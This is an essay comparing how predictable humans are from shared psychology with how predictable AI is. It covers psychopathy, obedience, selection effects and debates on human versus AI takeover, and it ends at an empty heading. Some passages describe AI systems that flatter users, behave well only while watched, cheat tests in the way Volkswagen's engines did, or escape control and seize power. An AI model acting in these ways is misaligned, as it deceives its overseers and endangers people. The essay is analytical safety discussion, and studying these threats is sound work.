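# How Well Shared Human Psychology Predicts People: Psychopathy, Obedience, Atrocity and Unchecked Power

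## What it means to predict people from a shared human nature

People predict one another partly by assuming that other minds work like their own. Much of ordinary life, such as driving, lending and eating food that someone else cooked, depends on this assumption because nobody has time to study every stranger. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also use it as a reason to trust humans more than machines. Whether it justifies that trust depends on the several narrower assumptions it contains, which people usually make together.

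A woman going away for a week gives her house keys to a new neighbour so that he can water the plants. She has spoken with him twice. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) observe that trust in a person or a system usually tracks insight into their intentions and abilities, which comes from direct checks, a track record or both. The woman has almost nothing of either. She still expects him not to steal her furniture, and she is very probably right.

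### What holds the expectation up

One basis for such predictions is a common evolved make-up. The neighbour presumably has the same basic emotional equipment as she does, including a capacity for shame and some wish for other people to think well of him. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary argument for this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008): complex mental machinery needs many genes working together, and a gene that depends on another gives little advantage until the other is nearly universal. People with this common make-up still differ from one another in tens of thousands of ways, and each has a unique combination of genes, as Tooby and Cosmides note in *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990). They trace both the universals and the differences to the same evolutionary process. So the neighbour may well be greedier than she is, and the claim is only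 that greed and shame work in him roughly as they do in her.

She also uses her own mind as a model, without needing a theory of how neighbours behave. She imagines having someone's keys, notices that she would feel awful about robbing them, and expects her neighbour to feel the same. Adam Smith described this method in 1759, in a passage that opens *Changing Places*, a psychology paper on emotional perspective taking. He wrote that the imagination shows us another person's feelings only by representing "what would be our own, if we were in his case."

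Yudkowsky named this procedure "empathic inference" in *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008). A human brain is far too complicated for anyone to predict by calculating what its neurons will do, but the predictor can use her own brain as a model because it is of the same type. She gives it the other person's beliefs and circumstances and uses its response as her prediction. She need not be angry herself to work out what an angry man will do, and she may never consciously ask what she would do in his place. The method takes almost no effort, but it also explains almost nothing, as the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Empathic Inference* notes, because it yields a prediction without revealing the mechanism behind it. Its accuracy also depends on the two brains really being of the same type, which she can't check with the method itself.

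The last basis for these predictions is long experience of how people behave under ordinary checks. The neighbour looking after the woman's plants lives forty feet away. She knows his name, the police would know where to look, and the rest of the street would hear about it if he did something wrong. Her trust also gives him something to live up to. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mindreading* (2026), an introduction to how people work out each other's thoughts and feelings, describes a similar effect. Telling a woman named Sandrine that you know she wants to be on time sets up an expectation about how such a person ought to act, and may change what she does next. People are predictable partly because they put so much effort into making each other predictable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, claims in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that society spends most of its productive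 capacity coping with not knowing which humans to trust. That is surely too high, but locks, audits, contracts, references and courts do cost a lot of money.

Using oneself as a model and drawing on experience are separate skills, and philosophers distinguish them. Spaulding's *Cognitive Empathy* separates imagining oneself in another person's situation from inferring that person's perspective using everything one knows about the situation and about people in general. An insurer pricing burglary cover relies only on inference and does not need to imagine being in anyone's situation.

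In daily life the supports nearly always lead to the same prediction, so it is hard to tell which of them made it accurate. The woman who comes home to dry furniture and damp plants may have learned only that people seldom burgle a house when they would be the sole suspect, even if she feels she has learned something about human nature.

### The prior, and how evidence moves it

A prior is what one believes before seeing evidence about a particular case. The shared-psychology prior is how one expects a person to act when one knows only that they are human. Information about the individual should change that expectation.

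Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that of 1,000 possible neighbours, 10 would steal from the house. Before she knows anything else, the woman should put the chance that hers is a thief at 1 percent. Now he asks what hour she will be back on Sunday and whether anyone else has a key. Suppose 6 of the 10 thieves would ask this, and so would about 59 of the 990 honest neighbours, who merely want to get the watering right. Among the 65 people who ask, 6 are thieves, so the chance is now about 9 percent. The general rule is

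odds afterwards = odds before × (how often thieves do this ÷ how often honest people do this).

Here the odds of 1 to 99 grow tenfold, to 10 to 99. She should be warier, but the neighbour is still most likely honest. If she had started from one thief in five, the same question would have raised the probability that the neighbour is a thief to 71 percent. The prior matters most when there is little evidence about the individual. It also matters when the evidence is something anybody can produce. If thieves and honest people are equally charming, charm multiplies the odds by one, so they don't change.

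The 1 percent comes partly from her own traits. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, a study of how people rate their own morals, points out that one's own traits are a reasonable cue to what others are like when nothing better is available. An honest woman and a burglar will therefore start from different numbers. This produces what psychologists call the false consensus effect, in which people who make a given choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who chose otherwise. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* cites a meta-analysis of 155 tests that found the effect reliable and of moderate size.

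### Why AI comes into the question

Suppose the woman gives her door code to an AI agent that handles her deliveries. She can still ask herself what she would do in its place, and probably will without meaning to. But the agent did not evolve as she did, so her answer may have no bearing on what it does. She also has little experience with such agents, and the checks that restrain a neighbour, such as gossip, prison and having to meet her on the stairs, would not obviously restrain software.

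David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, concludes in *Reasons not to trust AI* that humans deserve more initial trust than AI does. He thinks evolution tuned our sense of trust to subtle cues that most people find hard to fake, such as nervousness when lying, and he sees no reason to expect the same cues from an AI. In his view, passing the bar exam is stronger evidence of legal competence in a human than in a machine. In terms of the rule above, he claims that shared history both gives humans better starting odds and helps the observer judge how strong a given piece of behaviour is as evidence. Losing that second benefit may be the more serious problem with AI, because enough good evidence can correct bad starting odds, but only if the observer can tell what the evidence means. Krueger adds that developers train AI systems on human approval, which teaches them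 to look trustworthy whether or not they are.

How large the head start should be is less clear. According to the wiki entry on *Empathic Inference*, an AI will lack human-like motivations unless someone explicitly programs them in. That fits poorly with current systems, which learn from an enormous body of human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that the less human-like an AI's motives are, the harder people will find it to predict how those motives apply in a new case. He also thinks that training on human text plausibly gives AI systems human concepts such as honesty very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape the systems' motives. Even so, he finds it quite plausible that their motives are strange. Askell and colleagues write that Claude "may be humanlike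 in many ways" but is not human. On this view, an AI might share human psychology to some degree through training on human writing.

The human side of this comparison with machines has a problem too. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith said he also felt "not great" about a human having arbitrary power over everyone else, and he doubted that humanness had much to do with the danger. Expectations about people that work well when deciding whom to trust with house keys might be a poor guide to what someone would do with that much power.

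### Four ways to be wrong about a human

Suppose the woman comes home to an empty house. At least four different things could have gone wrong with her prediction.

The neighbour may have a different make-up. If so, he imagined her coming home to bare rooms and felt nothing, whereas her own brain supplied guilt when she simulated him. The standard example of such a make-up is psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy, manipulation and impulsive or antisocial conduct. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky warns that empathic inference breaks down for minds that "fail to feel emotions you would feel". He is writing about aliens and AI, but the argument also applies to humans.

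Or he is much like her, and she misjudged his situation. She had pictured herself holding the keys on a quiet evening with nobody shouting, but on Wednesday night someone he owed money to was standing in his kitchen. Had she pictured that, she might have predicted him correctly from how she would react herself. *Changing Places* splits perspective taking into two judgments, one about how I would react in that situation and one about how this person differs from me. If she misjudged his situation, she went wrong in the first judgment; if she missed a difference in his make-up, she went wrong in the second. Many readers of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which ordinary volunteers followed orders to give a stranger what they took to be electric shocks, see a misjudged situation on a large scale. There is some evidence that actually being in the other person's situation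 helps. *To Understand Others' Minds, 'Being' Them Beats Reading Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by Haotian Zhou and colleagues, who found that people judged another's emotions more accurately after being in the same situation than by watching the person's face and body. The participants expected the opposite, even after trying both.

A third possibility is that the situation lies outside common experience, as when a reserve policeman is ordered to shoot civilians or nobody can remove a ruler. When an observer misjudges a situation, someone better informed could have supplied the missing knowledge. Here hardly anyone has that knowledge, not even the person whose conduct is in question, who may sincerely promise to behave well and be wrong. Unchecked power is rare because, as Askell and colleagues point out, people who seized power have needed soldiers,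 officials and citizens to go along with them, and enough refusals could stop them. Most of what we know about powerful people is therefore about people whom somebody could still refuse. The line between these situations and misjudged ones is probably blurry for any observer, since a situation can be partly familiar, as it was for Milgram's volunteers, who were used to taking orders but not to the laboratory.

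Finally, a prediction about people in general can fail when the person in question has been selected in some way. Suppose the woman did not pick her neighbour, and he knocked on her door to offer. Keep the earlier numbers, and say that half of the 10 thieves would make such an offer unasked, against one in forty of the 990 honest neighbours. That gives 5 thieves among roughly 30 volunteers, or about one in six, so her estimate of one in 100 for the whole street is far too low for the man at her door. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to compare a human who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it. Davidson starts with a range of beliefs about how decent a randomly chosen person is, but insists that the relevant person is the sort who would actually take over. Such a person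 is more likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a manipulative streak that psychologists call Machiavellianism. Davidson accounts for selection in the AI's case too, since an AI that seized power would also be worse than the average AI. Selection matters less when people vary less, and if everyone were about equally decent, even the winner of a ruthless contest for power would be about as decent as anyone else.

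Of these four, only a different make-up is clearly a case where human nature was not shared. Where the situation was misjudged or unfamiliar, the woman and the neighbour may be so alike that she would have emptied the house too. Selection is an intermediate case. Her prior was sound for the population, but she applied it to an unrepresentative member, and the selection may well have picked out an unusual make-up. The distinction affects both what a failed prediction proves and how to remedy it. If a thousand people all obey a terrible order, that is poor evidence that human minds differ and rather good evidence that observers do not know how people behave under orders. Screening individuals might identify the man without guilt, but it will do little about a situation in which nearly anyone would give in.

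A commenter under the original post of *Humans in Funny Suits* complained that a general warning against assuming aliens are like us is very weak advice. The commenter thought a warning to distrust your judgment when drunk was far more useful, because it lets you be less certain when drunk and more certain when sober. The same complaint applies to any general warning about trusting humans. The assumption that other people are like us plainly works most of the time, or nobody would trust anyone else with their keys. We need to know how often it misleads us, and in which situations.

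## The view that a common make-up makes people far easier to predict than AI

People who trust humans more than AI often rely, knowingly or not, on a claim from evolutionary biology that all people have the same mental machinery and differ mostly in how it is set. If that is right, the mind of the woman who lent out her keys is close to a working copy of her neighbour's, whereas nobody has anything like that for an AI.

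### Why complex machinery spreads to everyone

Yudkowsky's argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* is about complex adaptations, traits that need many genes working together, such as eyes or the capacity for fear. Mutation does not produce all those genes at once, so they have to spread through a population one after another. Suppose gene B is useful only in a body that also has gene A. While A is rare, B is usually useless, so natural selection barely favours it. Once nearly everyone has A, B is useful in nearly everyone and can become common too. A gene that needs both can then spread, and so on until dozens of genes depend on one another.

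Suppose only some people had the machinery. Yudkowsky gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried independently by 10 percent of the population. The chance that a given person has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. If half the population carried each gene, one person in 64 would have all six, and at 99 percent, about 94 people in 100 would. Even a person with all six would pass on only about half of them to each child. Natural selection therefore has almost no complete mechanisms to act on until the genes are common.

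Tooby and Cosmides, who made the scholarly version of this case, rely mainly on that scrambling. A womb and everything that goes with it takes thousands of genes. Both sexes carry nearly all the instructions for both the female and male designs, and a single gene on the Y chromosome determines which set the body uses. If only women carried the genes for a womb, and only men carried the ones for male organs, their children would be random mixtures with some of the parts for each sex and a full set for neither. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that two complex designs can coexist within a species only as alternatives that everyone carries, with a switch to select one. Yudkowsky treats the sexes as the only permitted exception to psychological unity, since neither can drive the other to extinction.

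One commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that gene B can spread when only 20 percent of the population has gene A, provided B does no harm on its own. Selection for B would just be five times weaker. That seems right, so A need not be nearly universal before B starts to spread. But the end result is probably much the same, because A becomes more useful as B becomes more common, and the two will tend to spread together.

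The same reasoning applies to brains, because they come from the same process as the rest of the body and even a fairly simple mental mechanism has many steps that depend on one another. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, which he says people in every known culture feel and show with the same facial expressions. The list leaves out guilt and pity, which limits its use to anyone deciding whom to trust with a house.

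### What can still differ

Tooby and Cosmides think people vary mainly in the settings of mechanisms they all share. Stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity but share the same basic design. Likewise, everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, while some people inherit a "shorter fuse". The neighbour might lose his temper over things the woman would shrug off, but once he is angry she knows roughly what to expect.

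Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of the genetic variation between people to disease. Parasites breed so fast that a strain adapted to one body could soon infect every identical one, which gives people with unusual proteins an advantage. They compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the brick one, but a person who knows one house can find the kitchen in all three. By their figures, about 85 percent of human genetic variation is among members of the same group, and only 7 percent is between what they call races. As far as genes go, then, a person could use herself as a model for a neighbour from another continent almost as well as for one from her own town, though he may have learned very different customs.

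A person who feels no guilt could fit into this picture in several ways. His capacity for guilt might be set very low, or it might be broken. Tooby and Cosmides suggest imagining that everyone began with an identical brain and then received 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places, along with a few larger ones. The larger lesions stand for mutations that disrupt a whole mechanism, such as the one that causes phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder. A mutation of this kind could perhaps also knock out guilt.

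Alternatively, the lack of guilt might be a strategy that works as long as few people follow it. A cheat does well among trusting people and badly among other cheats, so selection can keep a minority of cheats in a population indefinitely, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. If the strategy is complicated, everyone would still have to carry the genes for it, with a switch turning them on in only some people, because sexual reproduction would break up any large set of genes that only cheats carried. Tooby and Cosmides expect the switch to be a cue from the environment in most cases, since a child who can respond to its surroundings is better off than one committed from conception, but they do not rule out a genetic switch. The geneticist Razib Khan, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, thought there might be many rare personality types maintained by such selection.

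A defect and a strategy have different implications for deciding whom to trust. Defects should be rare, and Tooby and Cosmides compare the chance of wholly lacking a mental organ to that of lacking a pancreas or a spleen. A strategy can be more common the more it benefits the people who follow it. It also works only if others fail to notice it, so those people should be good at seeming normal. Khan gave a harmless example of how long a gap can go unnoticed. Perhaps 2 percent of people are "face blind", yet hardly anyone knew, because those affected worked around the problem and did not talk about it.

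Psychopathy is an important test of this view because the argument from genes is compatible with some people having no guilt or pity, and the woman relies on those feelings when she hands over her keys. Another commenter complained that being told humans share pity gives no information, since it varies from none, in psychopaths, up to some unknown maximum. That goes too far, because she does learn that whatever pity her neighbour has will respond to suffering and not to, say, badly arranged furniture. But whether he robs her depends heavily on how much pity he has, and she can't work out from facts about sexual reproduction how many people have almost none.

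Some scholars reject the idea of a universal human nature. The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *A Plea for Human Nature*, quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin, who called it "a superstition". Even if they are right, people may still be easier to predict than AI. In a 2012 discussion of the post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, one reader judged it "more wrong than right". Another observed that even if the boldest claims about differences of sex, race and culture were all true, human minds would still occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds. This relative claim is enough to support the view that people are easier to predict than AI, but it doesn't show that people are safe.

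### A tangle that nobody shares

Yudkowsky applied the argument to machines in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, partly because developers do not design such a system's motives. Instead, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, towards whatever produces higher-scoring behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares this to giving a plant water and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis. Scientists would struggle to predict a person's behaviour from their DNA, and AI engineers know even less about how a model's numbers produce its behaviour.

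A woman can predict her neighbour's behaviour without reading the neighbour's DNA because her own brain grew from nearly the same instructions. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky guessed that it would take "scientific lifetimes" to unravel a physical system as complex as a brain but unlike one's own.

Training could give AI systems very strange motives. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to squirrels. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, without knowing that winter is coming. Evolution could produce that urge far more easily than it could produce a squirrel that understands winter and plans for it. They think gradient descent also tends to produce whatever shallow drive improves the score soonest, and they give flattery as a present-day example. Developers wanted models that help people, but much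 of the training data fits "do what makes the user say you helped" just as well, and some models ended up flattering even users at risk of psychosis.

A drive like that can look harmless until the surroundings change. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared it to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat well before people invented fast food and Oreos. Technology turned a small gap between what people wanted and what was good for them into a large one by giving them new options. Soares expects the same of AI systems that are helpful today.

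In this comparison, humans look as strange as AI. Evolution selected for surviving offspring and produced creatures who love music and eat Doritos, which an alien watching apes on the savannah could hardly have foreseen. Human motives are also complicated, but another human can make sense of them because hers are much the same. She knows without any theory why someone might finish a packet of Doritos. The view therefore requires only that no human shares an AI's motives, even if those motives are no messier than ours. The junk-food example also suggests a limit to what shared motives can tell her, since new options can bring out behaviour in people that neither they nor anyone else had seen before.

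Yudkowsky and Soares believe that having similar brains helped to make people kind as well as predictable. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, they guess that our ancestors used their own brains as templates for working out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Imagining being someone else was never fully separate from the imaginer's own feelings, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. They think much of human sympathy grew from this overlap. An AI has no toes and feels no pain, and has to learn about humans from scratch as something unlike itself. On this account, the woman can predict her neighbour by imagining being him, and he holds back from robbing her partly because he cannot help imagining being her. Some psychopaths may be able to imagine being another person without wincing at that person's pain.

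They call this story oversimplified and do not claim that everyone shares the same values. They write that individual humans "differ a lot in their values", and an engineer who wanted reliable results should see this variety as a bad sign.

### Whether even bad rulers need other people

A human who takes over the world is the hardest case for this view, but several replies to Davidson's essay on human takeover defended a limited form of it. One commenter wrote that almost no competent human has extinction as a goal, whereas an AI that took over would have goals its makers did not intend, and pursuing many such goals would lead to extinction. The commenter also argued that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want concerns other people, so they need others to exist whether they want unconditional love or want everyone to cower in fear.

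Another commenter answered that nobody has ever had that much power, so nobody knows how a person would use it. Hitler protected his inner circle while he pursued genocide, but he needed allies. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with AIs he liked better, the commenter found it plausible that he would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. AI companions could be funnier, braver and more attractive than human ones, and a dictator who cared about nobody might prefer them. The first commenter conceded that there is no direct evidence but guessed that most people want human company too deeply to accept a substitute. This commenter added that even a world with few survivors could some day recover, which extinction would rule out.

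This is a fairly persuasive argument about survival because it does not require the ruler to be decent. Even a tyrant who wants to humiliate people must keep some of them alive. It is a much weaker reason to trust anyone with such power, since the ruler could still commit nearly any atrocity short of extinction. It also concerns people in general, and Davidson's point was that whoever seizes the world will not be typical. Finally, it assumes that a tyrant could not get the same satisfaction from machines, which may well be true but is untested because no tyrant has yet had that option.

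### Can an AI be safe without being like us?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith disputes both the claim that AI's motives must be alien and the claim that alien motives must be disastrous. On the first, he thinks the comparison with evolution misses an important difference. Natural selection could never have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently no human had the concept. AI developers can aim at honesty directly, since a language model learns the concept early from human text. Carlsmith acknowledges that the model may still understand honesty without caring about it.

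He also uses "human-like" in an unusually broad sense. A motive counts if it is built from human concepts, even if no human has ever had it. An AI that wanted only to maximise the number of paperclips would qualify, provided it understood "paperclip" as we do. Shared concepts would let the woman understand what her AI delivery agent is after, but she could not predict its next move by asking how she would feel, as she does with her neighbour.

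Carlsmith's second argument is that safety may not require human-like motives. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that reshapes the whole future to suit its values, and Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could be ruinous there. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such an AI needs to judge whether an action is acceptable, which he thinks leaves more room for error than choosing the best possible future. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and then does something terrible. Carlsmith points out that two honest people would also disagree about some far-fetched examples. Image classifiers, too, can be reliable enough for everyday use even though certain altered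 pictures fool them but wouldn't fool a human.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that this way of thinking fails for very capable AI. The commenter argued that a system that aims only for a high score will behave well for as long as it cannot escape control, so its good record is little help in predicting what it will do once it can. Carlsmith partly shares this worry. He treats an AI that deliberately behaves well under observation as a separate and serious danger, and he thinks alien motives are one plausible way for such an AI to arise.

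He also grants that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations, and he calls it "extremely scary" to depend on powerful systems that have them. If we knew that a classifier recognised cats exactly as people do, he writes, we would be more confident about how it would handle an unfamiliar picture. He adds that confidence can also come from how reliably a system has behaved in new conditions in the past. That seems a fair estimate of how much a common make-up helps the woman with the keys. It gives her a reason to expect good behaviour from her neighbour in situations where she has never seen him, and she would have to get that assurance about her AI agent in some other way.

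Carlsmith also points out that the usual argument for why slightly wrong values, pursued hard enough, lead to a worthless future would apply to small differences between two people too, or between one person at twenty and at sixty. He grants that AIs differ from us far more than we differ from one another. But nobody has worked out how similar to the rest of us a person would need to be before we could safely let them remake the world.

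## The view that the human prior is weaker than the comparison assumes

Some writers on AI safety think the case for trusting humans over machines stretches evidence from everyday life much too far. Plenty of people know from experience what neighbours do with house keys, but that experience doesn't include anyone with control of the whole world. These writers can accept that a neighbour is easier to predict than an AI in ordinary life, but they doubt that the advantage lasts once someone has more power than anyone has ever had, or faces choices that no human has faced.

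### Human safety problems

In two posts from December 2018, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that many safety problems in AI systems probably have counterparts in humans. Machine learning systems often fail under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those in training. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen because they cause mistakes, such as altered pictures that fool image classifiers. Human values also took shape in a fairly narrow range of conditions, and Dai saw no reason to expect them to hold up much better outside it.

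He thought even an AI that sincerely served its owner could do damage. It might give people power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent pleasures far more addictive than today's video games and social media. An AI that tries to discover what its owner most wants is searching for whatever gets the strongest "yes", and a search for adversarial examples works the same way. It could find a moral argument that is wrong but almost irresistible, and pass it on in good faith.

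Other people's AIs might do the same on purpose, and Dai expected attackers to have the advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error because it can easily check whether the target has changed their mind. An AI defending someone has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. A person could refuse all contact with the outside world, but would then stop learning from anyone.

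Dai said the analogy had changed how he pictured people. He had thought of them as software with a few bugs that show up in rare cases, but he came to think that they probably behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, surrounded by many in which they behave badly. Both views lead us to expect that a neighbour will water the plants, but they lead to different expectations about what he would do as emperor.

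The best reply in the comments was that people can reason. One AI safety researcher expected quick moral intuitions to fail badly in unfamiliar situations, but thought people might notice through explicit reasoning when something was wrong. Reasoning has also worked in settings very unlike the ones where it evolved. Humans run hospitals and parliaments tolerably well, and our ancestors had neither. This is a real difference from image classifiers, which can fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning check each other, but that both can go wrong in the same direction, as when people argue themselves into what they already wanted. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases where humans had exploited this weakness in other humans without AI.

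Another commenter thought the danger came from reasoning. On this view, if someone's theory of society implies that he should kill a whole class of people, his best protection is a gut feeling that killing them is wrong. Dai replied with a case where gut feelings give little guidance. You discover that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and you have to decide whether you may switch it off. The answer might depend on whether you save the game first, whether you intend to reopen it, or whether an identical copy is running elsewhere. Leaving it on forever isn't a safe default either, since the computer might do far more good if used for something else.

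Someone else asked how human values could be mistaken if they are the standard an AI is supposed to meet. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought people's reactions become close to random in situations far enough from anything familiar, and that it would be strange to treat a random reaction as what someone really wants.

Few of the researchers who replied denied that some situations make people behave badly. They disagreed more about how urgent the problem was, and one doubted that the remedies for humans would look much like those for software. Dai advised AI designers against assuming that humans are safe and then trying to show that an AI stays safe when it joins a team of them. He thought AI might help people reflect better, or that people might eventually hand power to AIs designed for safety from the ground up. But he offered an analogy and no measurements, and later said he would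 love to see empirical evidence of how serious the problem is.

### Would a human or an AI make the worse dictator?

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson applies this distrust to the choice between an AI takeover and a human one, and leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that people on average fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI models of the time seemed to him nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless. He expects some of this difference to last because people and AI models are shaped differently. Natural selection favoured selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, and selfishness still often benefits people within their own lifetimes. Developers try to reward only good behaviour in their models, and can monitor what a model does, and to some extent what it thinks, far more closely than any parent can monitor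 a child.

Davidson thinks a human dictator could be very bad, because humans vary so much and those who seize power are likely to have dark traits. Such a person might torture people for revenge or for fun. An AI that seized power with strange goals might do terrible things to people in its way, but it would have no reason to want them to suffer. One commenter listed human motives for cruelty, including envy, religious dogma, deterrence, sexual desire and ideas of justice, and thought an AI would lack most of them unless someone put them there. That doesn't follow for systems that learn from human writing, which is full of these motives. Davidson relies on later training to reward kinder conduct.

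He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely to make a catastrophic blunder, such as mishandling a threat, although a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid this.

Davidson himself raises the most interesting objection. We have a fair idea of how much human values vary, but we know much less about the values of future AIs. AIs might have better values on average but vary much more, so the few that seize power could be worse than the people who would. In an invented example, everyone gets a score for how well they would treat the rest of us as ruler, and the scores follow bell curves. People average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and AIs average 60, with a standard deviation of 25. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, that includes about 2 percent of the people and 12 percent of the AIs. The people in this group average about 26, and the AIs about 18.

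But Davidson doubts that a cutoff on a single score determines whether an AI takes over. An AI with excellent goals might still want power to achieve them, and he thinks it would be stopped mostly by a separate commitment to cooperation, law and other people's freedom. If an AI did seize power, we would learn that its developers had failed to instil that commitment, but we would learn less about whether they had also failed to make it kind. In the extreme case where kindness and that commitment are unrelated, the AI that took over would still score 60 on average. He expects a much tighter link in humans, because much the same traits that lead someone to seize the world would make them a cruel ruler.

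Much therefore depends on whether an AI can lose its restraint and keep its good values. One commenter thought that if alignment is hard, AIs are more likely to take over, and the ones that do will have worse values. This seems a serious problem for Davidson's argument, because the same training, at the same company and probably under the same deadline, would produce both the restraint and the values.

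Other commenters disputed his starting point, that AI models behave better than people, arguing that the models don't face human incentives and that people sound nicer than they act. One expected AIs to behave much as we do once they could gain and lose what we can. Another quoted an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the other, compared with about 37 percent for humans. But the model had no use for its winnings. In a second experiment, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over several generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to. All these models are now long out of date, and even results from current models would be weak evidence about a dictator.

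Davidson concedes that future training may produce less pleasant characters. Developers may train AIs mostly on long tasks such as writing software, with a computer scoring the results. This would reward a dislike of wasted time or a hunger for hard problems. An AI with such drives might use the future for something humans would find mostly worthless. He suggests training a coding AI inside a simulated company, where it has colleagues and customers and someone occasionally checks how it treats them.

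Several readers thought that his arguments, on balance, still favoured human control. One believed, with a lot of uncertainty, that a human takeover would be better in expectation, and pointed out that, according to the title, it only "might" be worse. Others argued that recovery is more likely under a human dictator, because he will grow old and die, and other people may be able to change his mind before then. The reply was that a dictator with a superintelligent adviser would ask it how to stay in power, and might also ask it how to stay alive. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts control by a small group of people among the world's most pressing problems, but the organisation still ranks AI takeover first.

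### Restraint that depended on other people

Even brutal conquerors usually spared most of their subjects, but Matthew Barnett, who made the point about Hitler's allies in the discussion of Davidson's essay, argued that this proves very little about how humans behave with great power. A conqueror needs soldiers to fight for him and peasants to feed the soldiers, so he has practical reasons to keep them alive and fairly content, whatever he feels about them. His conduct therefore can't show what he would want if he had machines to do the fighting and the farming.

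The same gap in the evidence should make us cautious about the opposite conclusion. Fear of rivals can make a ruler crueller than he would otherwise be, just as need can make a cruel man look kind. Davidson makes the hopeful point that many people with dark traits treat others badly because it gets them something, and someone who already owned everything would have less to gain from it.

Barnett doubted that anyone ever feels they own enough. Two hundred years ago nobody would have called air conditioning a basic need, but many people in hot places now do. He cited a common model in which satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so going from one billion dollars to two billion adds as much satisfaction as going from 1,000 dollars to 2,000. On this model, each extra dollar adds less satisfaction as a person gets richer, but it always adds some, so a ruler who cared nothing for other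 people would always have some reason to take what they had left.

It is harder to say how much everyday decency depends on needing other people. Two readers disagreed about this in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a thread of replies to an essay by Carlsmith. One quoted Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the baker's self-interest, not his benevolence, and argued that even a baker who cared about nobody would sell bread and obey the law, because cheats get caught and lose their customers. The other replied that business also relies on people who won't steal or lie even when they are sure of getting away with it, and that fraud is only possible because so many people are trustworthy. This reader guessed that about 1 percent of people deal with others purely transactionally, thought that this already does enough damage, and feared what would happen if 90 percent did.

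These readers agree about almost everything the woman with the keys will ever see, because her neighbour returns the keys whether he is kind or merely prudent. They would make very different predictions about a neighbour whom nobody could catch or punish and whom everyone needed.

### The King Lear problem

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, named a related difficulty after Shakespeare's King Lear. It is hard to predict how someone will treat you when they have power over you by watching them while they don't. Lear gives up his throne to the two daughters who flatter him most, and discovers their contempt as soon as they have power.

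Karnofsky meant this mainly as a warning about AI systems that behave well only until they can escape human control. He compares them to Volkswagen's cars. The company programmed some engines to run their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen by testing cars on real roads and working out how the cheating device operated. An equivalent test for an AI would mean giving it a real chance to overpower humanity, which nobody can do safely.

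Davidson's critics made much the same complaint about friendly AI models. One compared them to covert narcissists, who want you to like them but don't care about you. Another commenter questioned the distinction, asking whether someone who plays a kind character in every relevant situation hasn't simply become kind. A third answered that having just taken over the world is a relevant situation, and nobody has seen the model in it.

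But Lear's daughters were human, and he had known them all their lives. He presumably understood their emotions about as well as one person can understand another's, yet he chose wrongly. Sharing their psychology helped him little, because they knew what he wanted to hear and had good reason to hide their feelings until he had given away the kingdom.

A daughter who meant every word might also have turned cruel once she was queen. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, has an entry called "Power corrupts (or reveals)", and the two possibilities call for different precautions. If power reveals cruelty that was already there, a shrewder father or a better test of character might have found it in time. But if power corrupts, even a perfect reading of her mind on the day of the ceremony would have found an affectionate daughter.

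### Are humans different enough to be dangerous to each other?

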